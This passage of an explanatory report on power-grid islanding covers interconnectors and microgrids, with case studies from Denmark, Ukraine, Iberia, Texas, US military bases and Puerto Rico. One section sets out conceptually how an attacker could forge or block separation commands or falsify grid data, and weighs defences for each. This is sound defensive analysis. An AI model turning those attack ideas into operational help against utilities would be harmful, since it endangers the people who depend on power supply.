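The city also has no spare generating capacity. If its 40 megawatts come from five equal engines and one stops, the shortage is 8 megawatts with only 40 MVA still turning. The frequency falls at 1.7 hertz per second, leaving 1.5 seconds to shed another 8 megawatts. A cautious operator would serve only 32 megawatts from the start and keep one engine's worth spare. Solar panels would shorten the time available because they add power without inertia. Fast-reacting batteries could more than make up for that if they are charged and have grid-forming inverters.

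### Denmark's cell trial

Western Denmark had good reason to try this on a real network. Nielsen (2008) reports in *Co-generation and Operating Network Cells* that by 2007 the region's cogeneration units and wind turbines had enough capacity to cover its load. They still offered little protection against a blackout. They could run only while connected to the main grid, according to a case summary from the technology site IoT ONE, so they could not supply an island. Nielsen adds that relays tripped local generators after distant faults, and that conventional load shedding disconnected generators along with customers because both were on the same lines.

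The transmission operator, Energinet.dk, wanted to divide its network into cells, each connected to the high-voltage grid at one point and with a peak load of 50 to 60 megawatts. Its Cell Controller project, developed from 2005 to 2011, used an area around the town of Holsted. *The Danish Wind Case and The Bornholm Experiment* (Lund, 2012), by the operator's chief engineer, lists five cogeneration units with 37 megawatts of capacity, 47 wind turbines with 39 megawatts, and a peak load of 61 megawatts.

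Layered control software balanced the cell within a few seconds. The layers ran from individual generators through local substations to the cell's connection with the high-voltage grid. IoT ONE also describes a new monitoring system and a synchronous condenser, a rotating machine that produces no power but supports voltage and could set it for the cell.

Those numbers are far better than the invented city's. The cell had more capacity than it needed on a windy day, and on a calm day its cogeneration units could still cover 61% of peak demand, leaving a shortage of 24 megawatts. If the units had the same inertia for their size as those in the invented city, and the cell had suddenly separated during that shortage, the frequency would have fallen by about 4 hertz per second and reached 47.5 hertz in 0.6 seconds. Control that takes a few seconds would have been too slow, so the cell would have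 needed fast load shedding or enough warning to reduce demand before separating.

The trial succeeded at least in running the cell as an island. Teknologisk Institut's *Afrapportering Celleområdet* (2012), written while the institute was assessing the same area for another project, describes the island tests as successful and as a unique achievement nationally and internationally. It gives no frequencies or durations, so it is better evidence that the cell could run alone than of how well it did so.

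The project chose an area of about 1,000 square kilometres with few towns and no large companies, to avoid putting important customers at risk. It also left out the industry and airport at nearby Billund. That was sensible for an experiment, but the trial therefore provides little evidence about keeping a city's hospital district running through a real collapse. By October 2012 part of the equipment was out of service, and the remaining measurements were due to end that year.

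The Danish island of Bornholm ran on its own for longer, under easier conditions. Nielsen reports that it separated from Sweden's grid from 11 to 14 September 2007 at the request of the Swedish network company, and that its biogas generator disconnected during that time. Few places under attack would have Bornholm's advance notice or its spare capacity, with diesel and steam units totaling about 100 megawatts against a peak load of 55.

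### The break-up of Ukraine's grid on 23 November 2022

Ukraine's grid was already badly weakened when it split apart without any such preparation. After the previous week's attack, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of Ukrenergo, said that no thermal or hydroelectric plant was fully intact and that practically every key substation had been hit at least once, according to UBN's *The Russians have damaged almost all large thermal and hydroelectric power plants* (2022).

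On 23 November, Russian missiles struck at least 16 more power plants and substations in Kyiv and eight regions, according to OSW's *Kremlin energy blackmail. 274th day of the war* (2022). The grid's frequency fell, and Energoatom (2022), the state nuclear company, reported that this triggered emergency protection at the Rivne, South Ukraine and Khmelnytskyi nuclear plants, disconnecting all their reactors from the grid. The Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, which was no longer supplying Ukraine, lost the outside power it needed for its own equipment and had to start its diesel generators. Most thermal and hydroelectric plants also shut down, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Power outages reported across Ukraine as Russia attacks energy infrastructure*, and all of the Kyiv and Kharkiv regions lost power. The blackout also reached parts of Moldova.

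*Holding the Grid* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian think tank DIXI Group, calls the event a "large-scale system disintegration" and concludes that substations are critical to keeping the grid together. In a controlled split, the islanding scheme sets the boundaries and sheds load so that generators can keep running. In this event, missiles and protective relays determined what stayed connected, and the generators' own protection switched them off after the frequency had dropped.

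That order of events also made the outage longer. Babel's *All power plants in Ukraine are gradually returning to work* reports Ukrenergo's statement that recovery took longer than after earlier attacks because the nuclear plants had shut down. Hydroelectric and thermal plants came back first and nuclear units later. Zaporizhzhia had outside power again on the morning of 24 November, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine 'doing everything possible to restore nuclear generation as soon as possible'*. That evening the grid was still meeting less than half of the country's needs. An island that survives can therefore make an outage shorter as well as less severe, even if it serves only a small share of customers, because its generators are already running when restoration begins.

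It is much less certain that controlled islanding would have worked that day. The example on the 39-node network has one fault in an otherwise intact grid. Ukraine had damage at many sites, a shortage of generation before the attack began, and a heavy dependence on large reactors. Large reactors are awkward to run in a small island because losing one removes so much of the supply. A boundary planned in advance might also have run through a substation that no longer worked. Prepared islands around some hydroelectric or thermal plants might have kept running, but they probably would not have kept most of the country's load supplied.

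### What islanding needs, and how an attacker could use it

An islanding scheme depends on accurate data about which generators are moving together, how much power is crossing each possible boundary, and which switches are open. If an attacker falsifies that data, the scheme may split the grid in the wrong place or not split it at all. Using only local relays leaves fewer communication links to attack, but each relay then measures only its own part of the grid.

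The switches on the boundary lines must also all open within a fraction of a second. If four of five lines open and the fifth stays closed, the island is still connected to the disturbance, and all the power flowing between it and the rest of the grid has to pass through that one line. Backup power at substations and the equipment that carries commands to them therefore matter, and the attackers in 2015 targeted both.

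Planners have to prepare load lists long before an emergency. In the invented city, they have to decide which 45 megawatts are critical and check that the switches can isolate them. If a hospital shares a line with several thousand homes, the city has to serve them all, drop them all, or install another switch. The Danish problem applies too, since a line with 10 megawatts of load may also have 6 megawatts of local generation, in which case shedding it reduces the shortfall by only 4 megawatts. The lists go out of date as people install solar panels and batteries, and an attacker who can edit them could make the scheme shed the hospitals first.

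The last requirement is that the equipment act only on genuine commands to separate. An attacker who triggered the scheme on a healthy grid could use the utility's own equipment to cause an outage. In the invented city, this would cut off 235 megawatts of demand. The main grid would still be running, so operators could reconnect customers fairly soon. After two hours, the unserved energy would be 470 megawatt-hours.

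If the scheme is blocked during a real collapse, the city loses 40 megawatts of critical load that the scheme would have kept supplied. The loss per hour is smaller than in the false alarm, but it lasts as long as the blackout. It exceeds the false alarm's 470 megawatt-hours after about 12 hours, and the harm to patients or water supply would probably exceed the false alarm's much sooner. Blocking could also let the disturbance spread to neighbouring areas that the split would have protected.

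Protecting against forged commands to separate tends to make islanding easier to block, and vice versa. A utility could require two independent signals before separating, such as a command from the control centre and an abnormal local measurement. A forged command alone would then not split a healthy grid, but an attacker could block islanding by disabling just one of the signals. If either signal were enough, the attacker would have to disable both to block islanding, but a forged command alone could split the grid. Requiring any two out of three independent signals is a reasonable compromise, as long as the three do not share the same network or software.

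An attacker could also block islanding more slowly, by causing a few false separations. Each one blacks out most of a city for no benefit, so the utility may switch the scheme off and be without it when a real collapse comes. To keep the scheme in service, the utility would need to be able to show quickly that a separation was false and trace the command to its source.

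## What connections between grids add and what they spread

An area that separates from the main grid loses whatever power its neighbours were sending. Interconnectors can cover a shortage and supply the first power for a restart, but they can also carry a failure from one grid into the next. An alternating-current link ties both grids to a single frequency, so a shortage on one side slows the generators on both. A direct-current link passes a chosen amount of power between grids that keep their own frequencies. It stops most disturbances at the border, but it helps a struggling grid automatically only if engineers have programmed it to.

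### A model with a best number of links

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, asked whether an isolated network could reduce its largest failures by connecting to another one. Their model drops units of load onto random points in a network. When the load at a point reaches the number of lines attached to it, the point fails and sends one unit down each line, which may cause neighbouring points to fail too. A small fraction of the load disappears on the way, so every cascade stops.

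The main simulation joins two networks of 2,000 points each. Each point has three lines inside its own network and, with probability $p$, one line to the other network. As $p$ rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, or roughly 150 connecting lines, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by 70%. The chance rose again as more lines were added.

In an isolated network each failure causes one further failure on average, which is why most cascades stay small and a few become enormous. If two networks both have $z$ internal lines per point, a failure in one causes on average

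$$1 - \frac{p}{1+z} \text{ failures at home and } \frac{p}{1+z} \text{ next door.}$$

With $p = 0.075$ and $z = 3$, each failure causes an average of 0.981 new failures in its own grid and 0.019 in the neighbouring grid. The small difference from 1 compounds, so after 100 steps the average number of new failures in the original grid is 15% of what it would have been without the links, ignoring load that comes back. The neighbour usually absorbs the diverted load. With too many links, the load returns more easily and the neighbour's own cascades spread to the original grid more often.

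The largest cascades across both networks combined kept growing as links were added, even while each network on its own became safer. Most of this growth came from the extra load the new lines let the system carry. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal lines with connecting ones, which kept total capacity the same, the largest cascades barely grew. This suggests that an interconnector with spare capacity is safer than one that trade keeps full, although the model does not include a market.

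When two networks are unequal, the best number of links also differs for each. When one had three internal lines per point and the other four, the weaker network did best at a $p$ of about 0.05 and the stronger one at about 0.3.

Brummitt and colleagues also used the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 points, joined by eight lines. Large cascades within one grid became smaller when the number of connecting lines rose from zero to eight, and smaller again at sixteen. With sixteen lines, the cascades that the first grid sent into the second became as large as the second's own only once the first received new load about 15 times as often.

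The model leaves out most of what the previous section described. Its load does not flow from generators to customers or follow the physical laws that divide current among lines, and the model does not include frequency or load shedding. Failures also begin at random points, whereas an attacker would choose them. Real grids may plausibly have a best level of connection somewhere between none and a great deal, but the model's figure of 0.075 is not a reliable basis for design.

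*Long-range Response in AC Electricity Grids* (2015) used a model closer to electrical physics and found a similar trade-off. Weak connections between regions kept disturbances from spreading but left less redundancy. In the extreme case, two regions connect at a single point, and if it fails, each has to operate alone. Such a grid breaks the usual planning rule that the loss of any one component must not interrupt supply.

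### Cutting up the German and Italian grids

Mureddu, Caldarelli and colleagues (2016) asked in *Islanding the power grid on the transmission level* whether whole transmission grids could run as separate pieces. They removed lines from models of the German and Italian grids, either at random or, to simulate a deliberate attack, starting with the lines that lie on the largest number of shortest paths through the network. They then checked whether each fragment could meet its own demand by adjusting the conventional power stations inside it, without overloading any line.

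Removing eight central lines split Germany's grid into three islands. All three could supply themselves if renewable sources met 40% of demand, about twice their share at the time. Because the renewable sources were spread out, less power had to cross the remaining lines. Raising their share from zero to 40% increased the number of working points by up to 30% when the same lines were removed.

In one case an additional cut helped. An island in south-west Germany could not support itself after 23 removals, but the 24th split it in two and one of the parts started working. This is a form of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road or power line makes a network perform worse. Mureddu and colleagues call it the exception rather than the rule, although their paper's subtitle is "less connections for more security". Once about 10% of the lines were gone, removing central lines also left fewer points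 working than removing lines at random.

The study probably overstates how well islands would work. It uses simplified, linear power-flow equations to test whether a balanced state exists, but doesn't test whether the generators would survive the seconds before reaching it. It also holds renewable output at an average level, which leaves out periods of low output such as windless nights. The simulated attack removes lines but leaves power stations intact, which makes the grid easier to defend.

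Later work has removed some of these simplifications. *Proactive Islanding of the Power Grid to Mitigate High-Impact Low-Frequency Events* (2019) checked its islands with the full alternating-current equations, but still only for steady conditions, and it did not work out the order of switching. It recommends forming a few islands where planners expect local damage and says that more islands "might be useful" against a coordinated attack at many points.

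*A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) tested islands of one to three substations against solar storms, which drive unwanted currents through long lines. In some scenarios, islanding raised the estimated losses because the currents moved elsewhere in the network. An attack on power stations would not produce such currents, but ordinary power flows shift in a similar way.

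### When large grids have split

In past separations, some islands have kept power and others have blacked out. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures reach internet facilities, describes both outcomes. When the European grid split into three islands in 2006, all three kept power after shedding load, but Italy in 2003 and the Iberian Peninsula in 2025 blacked out after separating.

In 2006 around 15 million households lost supply, but operators rejoined the islands in about 40 minutes because the generators were still running. Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity when its links failed in 2003. It could not shed load fast enough to make up for the loss, and some areas waited most of a day for power. South Australia lost power when its main link to the neighbouring state tripped during a storm in 2016, but it ran alone for more than two weeks in 2020 after another storm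 brought down transmission towers.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows both effects of connection within a single day. Generators in Spain began disconnecting because the voltage was too high. Each loss removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, three groups of plants in Spain totaling about 2,000 megawatts tripped within 20 seconds. Automatic load shedding then started in both countries but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Shedding load tends to raise the voltage further because lines then carry less power.

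Portugal had lost no generators until the last few seconds, but it lost power along with Spain. It is doubtful that Portugal could have saved itself by separating, because it was importing about 2 gigawatts from Spain. EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, put demand across the peninsula at 30.7 gigawatts just before the blackout, and Spain accounted for about 25 of those. On these rough figures, Portugal would have lost about a third of its supply by cutting the link.

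France was much less affected. Protective relays opened the alternating-current lines at the French border at 12:33:21, three seconds before the Iberian grid collapsed completely, according to a preliminary timeline from ENTSO-E (2025). A small area of France near the border lost power briefly. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, also report that a 1,310-megawatt French reactor disconnected a few minutes later. The grid in the rest of Europe kept operating normally.

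The lines that had opened to protect France were soon carrying power to Spain. Operators re-energised the first one at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link to Morocco at 13:04. Linnert and colleagues put the supply at 900 megawatts from Morocco and 700 from France, with the French supply later rising to as much as 2,000. Together, the two countries supplied at most 12% of Spain's demand before the collapse. This power was valuable because it arrived early, when Spain's own stations needed outside power to start. By 7 a.m. the next day, operators had restored 99.95% of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

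Portugal had no outside power at first. Its two black-start stations failed on their early attempts and started only at 16:11 and 17:26, and the first line from Spain came back at 18:36. Yet Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22, more than three hours before Spain did. This shows that a country can restart largely from its own stations if they work, but not that outside power was unimportant, because Portugal's grid is much smaller than Spain's.

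More links would probably not have prevented the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, told Reuters that even doubling interconnection capacity would not have stopped it (The Sun Malaysia, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*). Imports can make up for a shortage of generation, but Spain's problem was high local voltage that nobody brought down in time.

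### Texas and the Baltic states

Texas ran short of generation in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies. The grid operator's cuts to demand lasted about 70 hours and peaked at 20,000 megawatts. The state's direct-current links could bring in only about 1,200 megawatts, or 6% of that peak. The grid operator for the central states to the north also ran short in the cold, but it could import heavily from further east, and its cuts peaked below 3,000 megawatts.

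Each additional 1,000 megawatts of imports over those 70 hours would have supplied 70,000 megawatt-hours, if someone had the power to sell. The cold had left some of Texas's neighbours with little to spare. Texas came within minutes of a complete collapse, which its isolation would have kept largely inside the state. But that isolation also left customers with three days of deep cuts.

On 8 February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania deliberately disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids, with which they had shared a frequency since Soviet times. They ran as a single island until the following day, when they joined the continental European grid through Poland. Customers had no significant outages. However, the three operators had prepared for years and still had direct-current cables to Finland and Sweden, although the larger of the two Finnish cables had been out of service since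 December 2024. Their success is therefore little evidence of how they would handle a sudden separation under attack.

### Ukraine's twenty days alone and its European link

Ukraine's isolation began as a test of the same kind. According to the Ukrainian energy ministry's *Ukraine's Power Network Integration with EU ENTSO-E*, the grid disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian systems for a planned trial on 24 February 2022, hours before the invasion. The trial was meant to last about three days. The invasion ruled out reconnecting to Russia, and the link to Europe was not due until 2023, according to Swissgrid's *Emergency synchronisation of the power systems in Ukraine and Moldova* (2022).

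The Ukrainian and Moldovan grid ran alone for twenty days before European operators connected it to the continental grid on 16 March 2022. Ukraine and Moldova had asked for an emergency connection on 27 and 28 February, and the operators approved it on 11 March. They could move this quickly because the project had been under way since 2017. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe successful synchronisation with Ukraine and Moldova power systems* (2022) lists cybersecurity alongside electrical stability among the risks the operators had to manage. A link between grids also brings data connections between their operators, which an attacker might use even if no electrical fault crosses the border.

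Ukraine managed those twenty days with ample spare capacity and most of its power stations still working. Doing the same would have been much harder in January 2026, when available capacity was 7 gigawatts below demand.

The European operators have raised the import limit in steps. ENTSO-E's *European transmission system operators increase electricity export capacity to Ukraine and Moldova* (2024) announced an increase from 1,700 to 2,100 megawatts for that winter. In 2025, six national operators agreed to calculate the limits together, according to ENTSO-E's *TSOs launch new process to calculate net transfer capacity* (2025). By January 2026, the combined limit for Ukraine and Moldova was 2,450 megawatts, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Maximum capacity for electricity import from EU increases to 2,450 MW* (2026).

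Ukraine's share of the previous import limit was 75%, according to logos-pres.md's *Capacity of electricity imports to Moldova and Ukraine from the EU increased*. If the split stayed the same, Ukraine could import about 1,840 megawatts that January, a tenth of its demand, or about two and a half hours of full supply a day if spread evenly. This would help a great deal where some areas were without power for 17 hours, but it could not replace the lost power stations.

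Ukraine has often imported much less electricity than it could. In November 2026 it imported 197,000 megawatt-hours, 2.5 times October's total, according to 24 Канал's *Дефицит электроэнергии* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That averages 274 megawatts, about 15% of Ukraine's probable share of the January limit. Price is part of the explanation, since an intact interconnector can be half empty when using it isn't profitable. An expert quoted in РБК-Україна's *Імпорт електроенергії у більшості вечірніх годин стає збитковим або низькорентабельним* (2026) says Ukraine's price caps make imports unprofitable or barely profitable in most evening hours, when the country needs them most.

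Imported power also has to get from the western border to the places that lack it, so a higher import limit doesn't help a region that has lost its lines to the west. According to LB.ua's *Росія намагається розєднати енергосистему України а імпорт критично дорожчає* (2026), Russia has begun concentrating its strikes on individual regions, which makes it harder to move electricity around the country. Experts quoted there expect a shortfall of 2.57 to 6 gigawatts.

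Grid connections can also let Ukraine help other countries. In August 2026, heat and low water in the Danube forced Romania to cut nuclear output, and Ukraine had a daytime surplus it could export, according to LB.ua's *Румунія зупиняє атомні блоки і стикається з дефіцитом Україна готова допомогти електроенергією* (2026).

### The outage of 31 January 2026

On 31 January 2026, a power failure spread across the border between Ukraine and Moldova. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said two major lines had gone out at the same time that morning, one between Romania and Moldova and one between western and central Ukraine. Protective relays then disconnected substations in a cascade, and nuclear plants had to reduce their output. Kyiv's metro stopped, and much of Moldova lost power, including the capital. Officials blamed a technical fault and reported no sign of a cyberattack.

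In this account, the failures spread across the border because Moldova's supply depended on lines that pass through Ukraine's grid, as it had during the November 2022 blackout. The account shows the value of connections mainly through their loss, since both failed lines had carried power from the west towards areas that were short of it. The Moldovan government had promised another 400-kilovolt line by December 2025 but had not finished it. Another route might have kept the first two failures from spreading, which fits the models' finding that a few additional links can help a weakly connected network. However, Shmyhal gave his account on the day of the failures, and the two lines may have had a shared cause that would also have taken out a third.

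### Able to separate, or always separate

A permanently separate grid is always protected by its isolation, but it can't import power during a shortage. A connected grid that can separate when needed keeps the option to import, and it loses the protection only if its switches fail or the island it forms fails. As a rough example, imagine a region with 10 gigawatts of demand. An attack leaves it with 7 gigawatts of its own generation for ten days, and neighbours could send 2 more. Without a connection, the region loses the equivalent of 0.3 × 240 = 72 hours of its full demand. With one, it loses 0.1 × 240 = 24 hours.

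The link saves 48 load-hours in that attack. Suppose a failure in the neighbouring grid would black out the whole region for 12 hours, losing 12 load-hours. Permanent separation would break even only if there were four such failures for every attack of this kind. If the region could separate successfully in three out of four failures, it would take sixteen. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but long shortages favour the link because imports continue for as long as the shortage lasts.

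Separation becomes harder as imports grow. When the region is serving 9 gigawatts of demand with 2 gigawatts from outside, a sudden separation removes 22% of its supply, close to Italy's position in 2003. The region can keep importing if relays are ready to shed as much load as the link is carrying when it opens. Operators also need to know how their generators behave when the region is disconnected, which they can learn only by disconnecting it occasionally, preferably in mild weather with neighbouring grids ready to help.

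## How microgrids work and how they have performed

A microgrid lets a hospital, a military base or a small town connect to the main grid or separate from it. Because the site is small, its owners can practise separating far more often than a country can, and several have published what went right and wrong. Nearly all of this published experience comes from storms, equipment faults and planned tests.

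### A hospital through an outage

Suppose a hospital has solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator, and a storm brings down the line that feeds it. A relay at the hospital's connection to the grid continuously measures voltage and frequency. When either leaves its permitted range, the relay opens a switch that disconnects the hospital from the grid. If the switch stayed closed, the hospital's sources would have to supply the whole neighbourhood and would trip almost at once.

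Engineers have to decide how sensitive the relay should be. The Redwood Coast Airport Microgrid in northern California serves 19 customers, including an airport and a Coast Guard air station. Zoellick, Carter and Lehman (2026) report in *Redwood Coast Airport Microgrid* that its controls disconnect it from the grid even when the voltage dips for a fraction of a second, and usually reconnect it about 15 minutes later. Such dips caused more than 60% of its separations between March and August 2025. Unneeded separations do little harm if the changeover is smooth, but each one is another chance for something to fail.

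Once the switch is open, one source has to set voltage and frequency for the others. If a grid-forming battery inverter is already running, the lights may not flicker. If only the diesel generator can fill that role, the hospital has no power until the engine starts, and equipment such as ventilators and computers needs its own small batteries to keep running.

The controller then matches demand to supply. It might keep intensive care, operating theatres and water pumps on, and disconnect the laundry and office air conditioning. If the whole site has lost power, it restores loads in stages, because many motors briefly draw several times their normal current when they start.

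When grid power returns, the controller waits until the supply is steady. It then adjusts the island's voltage, frequency and cycle timing to match the main grid's, and closes the switch. Closing the switch before they match would send a surge through the generators.

Some microgrids need people to start them. Borrego Springs, a desert town in southern California at the end of a long transmission line, lost power for about four hours in June 2021. Borrego Sun's *SDG&E Outage* (2021) quotes the utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, as saying that the town's microgrid does not start automatically. Field staff first had to patrol the equipment and check that it was safe. A hospital there would have needed its own backup power until then.

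### Why rooftop solar switches off, and what a battery changes

Ordinary rooftop solar panels stop supplying power in a blackout, even at noon, because their inverters need a running grid to synchronize with. Safety rules also require them to disconnect, because panels that kept feeding a broken line could electrocute the crew repairing it.

A home or hospital can keep its solar panels working during an outage if it has a switch that disconnects the building from the grid and a battery with a grid-forming inverter. The battery's inverter creates the voltage, and the solar inverters follow it as they would follow the grid. The battery also absorbs surplus power and makes up the shortfall when clouds pass. Once the battery is nearly full, the controller has to reduce the panels' output, or the surplus would raise the frequency.

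At Borrego Springs, San Diego Gas & Electric tested whether a one-megawatt battery could lead the island, as diesel generators had done since 2013. *Grid Resiliency with a 100% Renewable Microgrid*, by Abcede, McGrath and colleagues, reports that the battery restarted a dead section of the network without outside power and that the section was stable in less than two minutes. During a planned separation from the main grid, the frequency never fell below 59.98 hertz, against a normal 60.

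Sudden changes in load were harder to handle. When the engineers switched on 400 kilowatts at once, the frequency fell to about 58.6 hertz, and when they switched it off, the frequency rose to 60.72. The battery corrected both within half a second. But some of the town's older rooftop inverters may disconnect below 59.3 hertz or above 60.5. A large pump starting up could therefore switch off part of the island's solar supply when it needs more power. If rooftop systems all reconnected at once after an outage, they could push the frequency high enough to switch some of them off again.

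Adding an ultracapacitor, which releases a small amount of energy very quickly, kept the frequency within those limits when the engineers added 850 kilowatts, but not when they removed the same amount. In two attempts at a one-megawatt step with a diesel generator running, the generator tripped. The utility ran all these tests on sections without customers, in a town whose demand peaks at about 14 megawatts. It is now adding 7 megawatts of batteries that hold 14 megawatt-hours, enough to supply half of that peak for two hours.

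### How many days the power lasts

A microgrid's endurance depends on how much energy it has stored and how quickly it uses it. If solar output is lower than demand, the number of days it can run is

$$T = \frac{B + kF}{L - S}$$

where $B$ is the energy in the battery, $F$ is the litres of diesel, $k$ is the electricity the generator makes from each litre, and $L$ and $S$ are the daily demand and daily solar output.

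Most of the numbers in this example are realistic ones from Redwood Coast. Its customers drew an average of 170 kilowatts while islanded, or 4,080 kilowatt-hours a day. Its battery holds 8,870 kilowatt-hours, and it has about 2,500 kilowatts of solar panels. If the panels yield 0.4 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt on a dark winter day, they supply 1,000 kilowatt-hours. That yield is close to what the smaller of its two arrays produced during the islanded hours of December 2022, which included a rainy day near the solstice. The example also adds a hypothetical 5,000-litre diesel tank and a generator that makes 3.5 kilowatt-hours from each litre, for another 17,500 kilowatt-hours.

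| Source | Energy | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| Full battery | 8,870 kWh | 2.2 |
| Diesel tank | 17,500 kWh | 4.3 |
| Solar in dark weather | 1,000 kWh a day | 2.1 |
| Total | | 8.6 |

If the operators use the battery first, it runs out near the end of the third day and the diesel lasts until the ninth. Once the diesel is gone, the panels could meet a quarter of demand, but only if the battery still had enough charge to set the voltage. The operators should therefore keep some charge in reserve while they still have diesel.

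Halving the load extends the time the site can run from 8.6 days to 25, because the panels then cover half of the remaining demand. Better weather has a similar effect. If each kilowatt of panels produces 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, the site lasts 24 days, and above about 1.6 it can run indefinitely. Redwood Coast's designers expected its main array to average about 3.5 over a year.

Losing equipment matters more than starting with a partly empty battery. A half-full battery shortens the time the site can run by 1.4 days, whereas a generator that won't start shortens it by 5.7 days, to less than three. With the generator working, the site needs 880 litres of diesel a day once the battery is empty. One delivery every five days would keep it running, if the roads are open and the supplier still has fuel.

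### Redwood Coast and Borrego Springs in service

Between July 2022 and August 2025, the Redwood Coast microgrid had to separate from the main grid 74 times. It kept its customers supplied in 63 of those cases (85%), and for 71.8 of the 80 hours in total. Control timing caused seven of the eleven failures, and engineers have since changed the software. Three happened because the site lacks a grounding transformer, which would keep voltages balanced after separation, and one originated on the utility's side. In all eleven failures, diesel generators at the airport and the Coast Guard station took over.

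The microgrid's longest test followed a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 20 December 2022. The microgrid supplied its customers for almost 15 hours of the nearly 16-hour regional outage. That was longer than its designers had expected, although a full battery could have lasted 52 hours at average load. The battery is also used to trade in the wholesale power market, so it is presumably only partly charged when many outages begin.

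The main solar array's output over the first three years was almost 90% below what the designers expected. The devices connecting it to the battery leaked current in humid weather, and all of them came from one manufacturer, so this was a common-cause failure that involved no attacker. The microgrid kept working because it could charge its battery from the main grid between outages, which would not have been possible during a long blackout.

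The best-known success at Borrego Springs was a planned operation on 21 May 2015. Lightning had damaged the town's transmission line, and repairing it would have caused a ten-hour outage. The utility instead ran the whole town on the microgrid from 8:45 a.m. to 5:30 p.m., and customers were without power for less than ten minutes, according to the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS (2015). Utility Dive reported that most of the electricity for the 2,800 customers came from a 26-megawatt solar plant.

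Those hours suited a solar plant. The California Energy Commission (2021), which helped fund the microgrid, describes a design that supplies the whole town by day and, when necessary, only critical loads at night. The new battery controls have not yet been used to power the town, because there was no outage or scheduled maintenance between the upgrade and the end of the project, and the utility did not cut the power just for a demonstration.

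### Military bases with the power cut

The US military cuts the power for demonstrations. The Belfer Center's *The Hidden Security Challenge* (2026) says that federal law requires the energy supply for critical missions at every installation to reach 99.9% availability by the end of 2030. Defense One (2025) reported that in April 2025 the Army had 32 microgrids operating, 27 under construction and 58 in design, and aimed to have one at every installation.

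A target of 99.9% allows almost nine hours without power a year. Redwood Coast would have met it even without the diesel generators, since its failures left only 8.2 hours uncovered in just over three years. But an average from ordinary years is weak evidence of how a site would perform in a ten-day blackout, because a base with only twelve hours of batteries and fuel could meet the target for years.

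Most military bases have traditionally given each important building its own diesel generator. A microgrid connects the generators so that each can supply other buildings if their generators fail. Suppose each generator has a 10% chance of failing during a grid outage. With ten separate buildings, there is a 65% chance that at least one loses power, possibly the hospital. If twelve generators share the load and ten are enough, the chance of a shortage is 11%, and operators can choose which loads to disconnect. These figures assume that the generators fail independently. Contaminated fuel could stop all twelve, and so could a fault in the microgrid's shared controller, which separate generators don't need.

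Since 2018 Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, has helped to disconnect 33 installations from the grid for up to 15 hours, affecting more than 800,000 people. MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* lists what went wrong:

- Backup batteries failed or ran down, which shut off communications rooms and then phones and computers.
- Generators stopped because nobody had serviced them or refuelled them during the outage.
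- Staff believed that a generator supplied their whole building when it supplied only part of it.
- Computer rooms overheated because the air conditioning was not on the emergency circuit.
- A drop in pressure as a switch reset set off a fire-suppression system and filled a hangar with foam.

Few of these faults would appear in an engineering drawing, and more generating capacity would have fixed hardly any of them. Since 2021, Congress has required each military branch to run at least five such exercises a year, and it recently extended the requirement to 2032.

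Longer tests can reveal problems that shorter ones miss. A 15-hour exercise, for example, won't show that a generator with a day's fuel would run out in a longer outage. *Powering Through the Dark* (Texas Military Department, 2026) reports that the Texas National Guard ran on microgrids alone for 72 hours in April 2026, more than 26 hours longer than the previous Defense Department record. Many exercises are more limited. One at Camp Humphreys in South Korea that month lasted eight hours and covered selected facilities, and some staff had to move elsewhere to keep working, according to *No power, no problem* (Nagan, 2026).

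Individual microgrids have also done well. *Marine Corps Air Station Miramar Battery Energy Storage System* (Solanki, Kleissl and Morales, 2026) reports that a new battery supported island operation during a base-wide black-start exercise at the California station. Yokota Air Base in Japan restarted from a complete shutdown using only its cogeneration plant, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Employing Microgrids for Installation Energy Resilience*. In January 2025, faulty equipment shut down a utility substation feeding Fort Hunter Liggett in California, but the Army's microgrid there kept critical loads running, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *US Army's Fort Hunter Liggett Microgrid Answers the Call to Duty*.

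It is less clear how many of the faults found in exercises get repaired. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2025) opened an evaluation of whether bases in the Indo-Pacific region had carried out the corrective work that followed their exercises.

### Puerto Rico's pooled batteries

Puerto Rico has gone furthest in putting storage into homes. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some communities had no electricity for nearly a year. Aoun Angueira (2026) reports in *As outages persist, Puerto Rico finds a way* that the island now has more than 207,000 rooftop solar systems for fewer than 3.2 million people, almost all with batteries. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, about 171,000 homes and businesses had batteries at the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 2,864 megawatt-hours, or an average of nearly 17 kilowatt-hours each.

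The grid operator, LUMA, uses many of these batteries to prevent blackouts as well as to get through them. When it expects a shortage, it notifies the aggregators. Their software discharges each battery, first into the owner's home and then into the grid, down to a reserve that the owner can change. Jones, who previously helped to run one aggregator's scheme, reports in *Lessons Learned from Puerto Rico's First Virtual Power Plant* (2026) that 5,726 customers were enrolled in August 2024. Enrolment had reached 81,104 by October 2025, after the regulator allowed aggregators to enrol customers automatically.

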